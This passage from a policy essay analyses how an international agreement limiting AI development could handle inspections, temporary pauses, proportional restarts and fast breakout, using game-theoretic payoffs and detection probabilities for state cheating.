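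A challenge inspection can provide the independent second check that raises the estimated chance of cheating from 34% to 84% or lowers it to 22%. It can also reveal military or commercial secrets, and Coe and Vaynman found that this is why states so often refuse inspections. A cheat could delete files in the 24 hours before inspectors get access. The draft treaty lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles during that time, but this would not stop the deletion. The annual quota of 20 inspections is also easy to exhaust. If a country has 100 monitored sites and each gives a false alarm in 5% of quarters, inspecting the false alarms alone would use up the quota.

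A limited number of inspections should therefore be automatic, with no veto, and reserved for the strongest suspicions. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that a country refusing to cooperate has something to hide, or could make the refusal itself a breach of procedure. The second rule is safer, because Iraq's obstruction of inspectors led American officials to conclude wrongly that it was hiding weapons programmes. Under that rule, a refusal can bring a modest penalty without being treated as proof of a secret programme.

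If an inspection is inconclusive, the suspected site can pause work for a fixed time while the investigation continues. Like a short price war in a Green-Porter cartel, the pause ends on schedule whether or not anyone cheated. The pause can also be partial. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' requests with an existing model, but it couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run.

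A pause at a declared site does not affect a hidden one, so a cheater with a secret data centre would readily accept it. The cheater could also spend the month preparing data and code for the day the pause ends. Finke sees this danger when developers expect any limit to expire. An accuser can also abuse the pause by inventing suspicions to disrupt a rival's business. Park's trade model suggests that accusations should burden both sides where no neutral judge exists. If an accuser had to pause a comparable site of its own, it would gain less from a false accusation, but it might also hesitate to make a true one.

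**A proportional restart.** Resuming a banned programme could end the agreement, so it needs much stronger evidence than an inspection does. In Gan's example a country gets 2.5 if both sides pause (R), 1.0 if both race (P) and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances (S). If the chance that the rival is cheating is p, waiting is worth 0.6p + 2.5(1 − p) on average, and restarting is worth 1.0. Restarting is better when

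p > (R − P) / (R − S) = 1.5 / 1.9 = 79%.

A single alarm puts the probability of cheating at 34%, which is not enough to justify a response. Two independent alarms raise it to 84%, which is enough. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the two alarms have a common cause, the probability is 67%, which is again too low. This comparison treats the decision as a single choice, so it leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence and the risk that a reputation for waiting might encourage cheating.

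The restart should be slightly smaller than the suspected violation. In the simulated arms race, matching five sixths of an apparent buildup deterred a patient cheat and harmed two honest states much less than matching all of it. If the rival seems to have gained three months, the victim would do two and a half months of work. The fraction comes from invented figures for weapons that add up one by one. AI progress may compound, so the right fraction for AI could be higher. A cheat can exploit the rule by hiding how much progress it has made, and a state that would rather race can exaggerate what it found. Both sides should therefore know the formula in advance, which also makes the restart harder to mistake for new cheating.

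In the game, cooperation resumes once a contrite player has accepted one punishment, but a government needs some evidence before it returns to an agreement. In the example, four clean checks bring the chance of cheating below 5% after one alarm, and eight do so after two independent alarms. A patient cheat can behave well until this probation ends, and a hostile rival can try to prolong it. Finke warns that if relaxing an agreement depended on the absence of AI incidents, someone could cause incidents to prevent it, and a probation with the same condition would have the same weakness. The terms for resuming cooperation must also cover whatever the victim's restart produced. The victim can delete a new model under supervision, but its researchers will remember how they built it, so the restart is only partly reversible.

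### When breakout is fast

A government may object that waiting for a second alarm is too risky, because each step in the sequence gives a cheater more time to complete an irreversible breakout.

How far this is true depends on how many checks fit into the response window. Suppose the checks are independent, come every three months, and are as accurate as before, and that cheating starts on the first day. The table compares responding to the first alarm with waiting for a second.

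| Response window | Cheat caught in time, one alarm | Honest country punished, one alarm | Cheat caught in time, two alarms | Honest country punished, two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 94% | 19% | 69% | 1.4% |
| 9 months | 88% | 14% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 6 months | 75% | 10% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 3 months | 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

In Gan's example, deterring cheating requires at least a 32% chance of detecting it in time. Waiting for two alarms meets that threshold if the window is nine months, but is too slow if it is six. When the chance of timely detection is below 32%, the objection to waiting for confirmation is right, because waiting gives a rival reason to attempt a breakout.

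A severe automatic response turns ordinary errors into disasters. Over Finke's five-year term, two honest countries would face 40 quarterly checks between them, with an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. If a single alarm triggered a military strike or an all-out race, the agreement would probably end that way even though nobody had cheated. Requiring two alarms against the same country in the same year would lower the chance of that outcome to about 13%.

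A state that dreads being overtaken has more reason to act early, but less than it might think. In Gan's example, if the state considered being overtaken as bad as certain catastrophe, its payoff for waiting while the rival advances would fall from 0.6 to −0.2, and the probability of cheating needed to justify a restart would fall from 79% to 56%. After one alarm, it should still wait if its initial suspicion was 5%, but not if it was above 11%. The fear of being overtaken therefore matters most between governments that already distrust each other.

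More frequent checks would let countries wait for a second alarm before punishing and still catch most cheating in time. If checks were monthly and just as accurate, a six-month window would contain six of them, and a rule that required two alarms would catch 89% of cheats in time and punish 3% of honest countries. But a month of power readings contains less information than a quarter's, so each check would probably be less accurate. Inspectors would do better to add a different kind of check than to repeat the same one more often.

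If the window has room for only one check, both rules fail, because a second alarm comes too late and acting on the first means punishing an honest country once in every 20 checks. The remaining option is to make breakout slower. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft may leave too little time to respond because it does not eliminate AI chips. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but they kept the chips so that people could continue using today's AI models. Plan A would instead put America's newest data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, leaving both with less computing power for a race.
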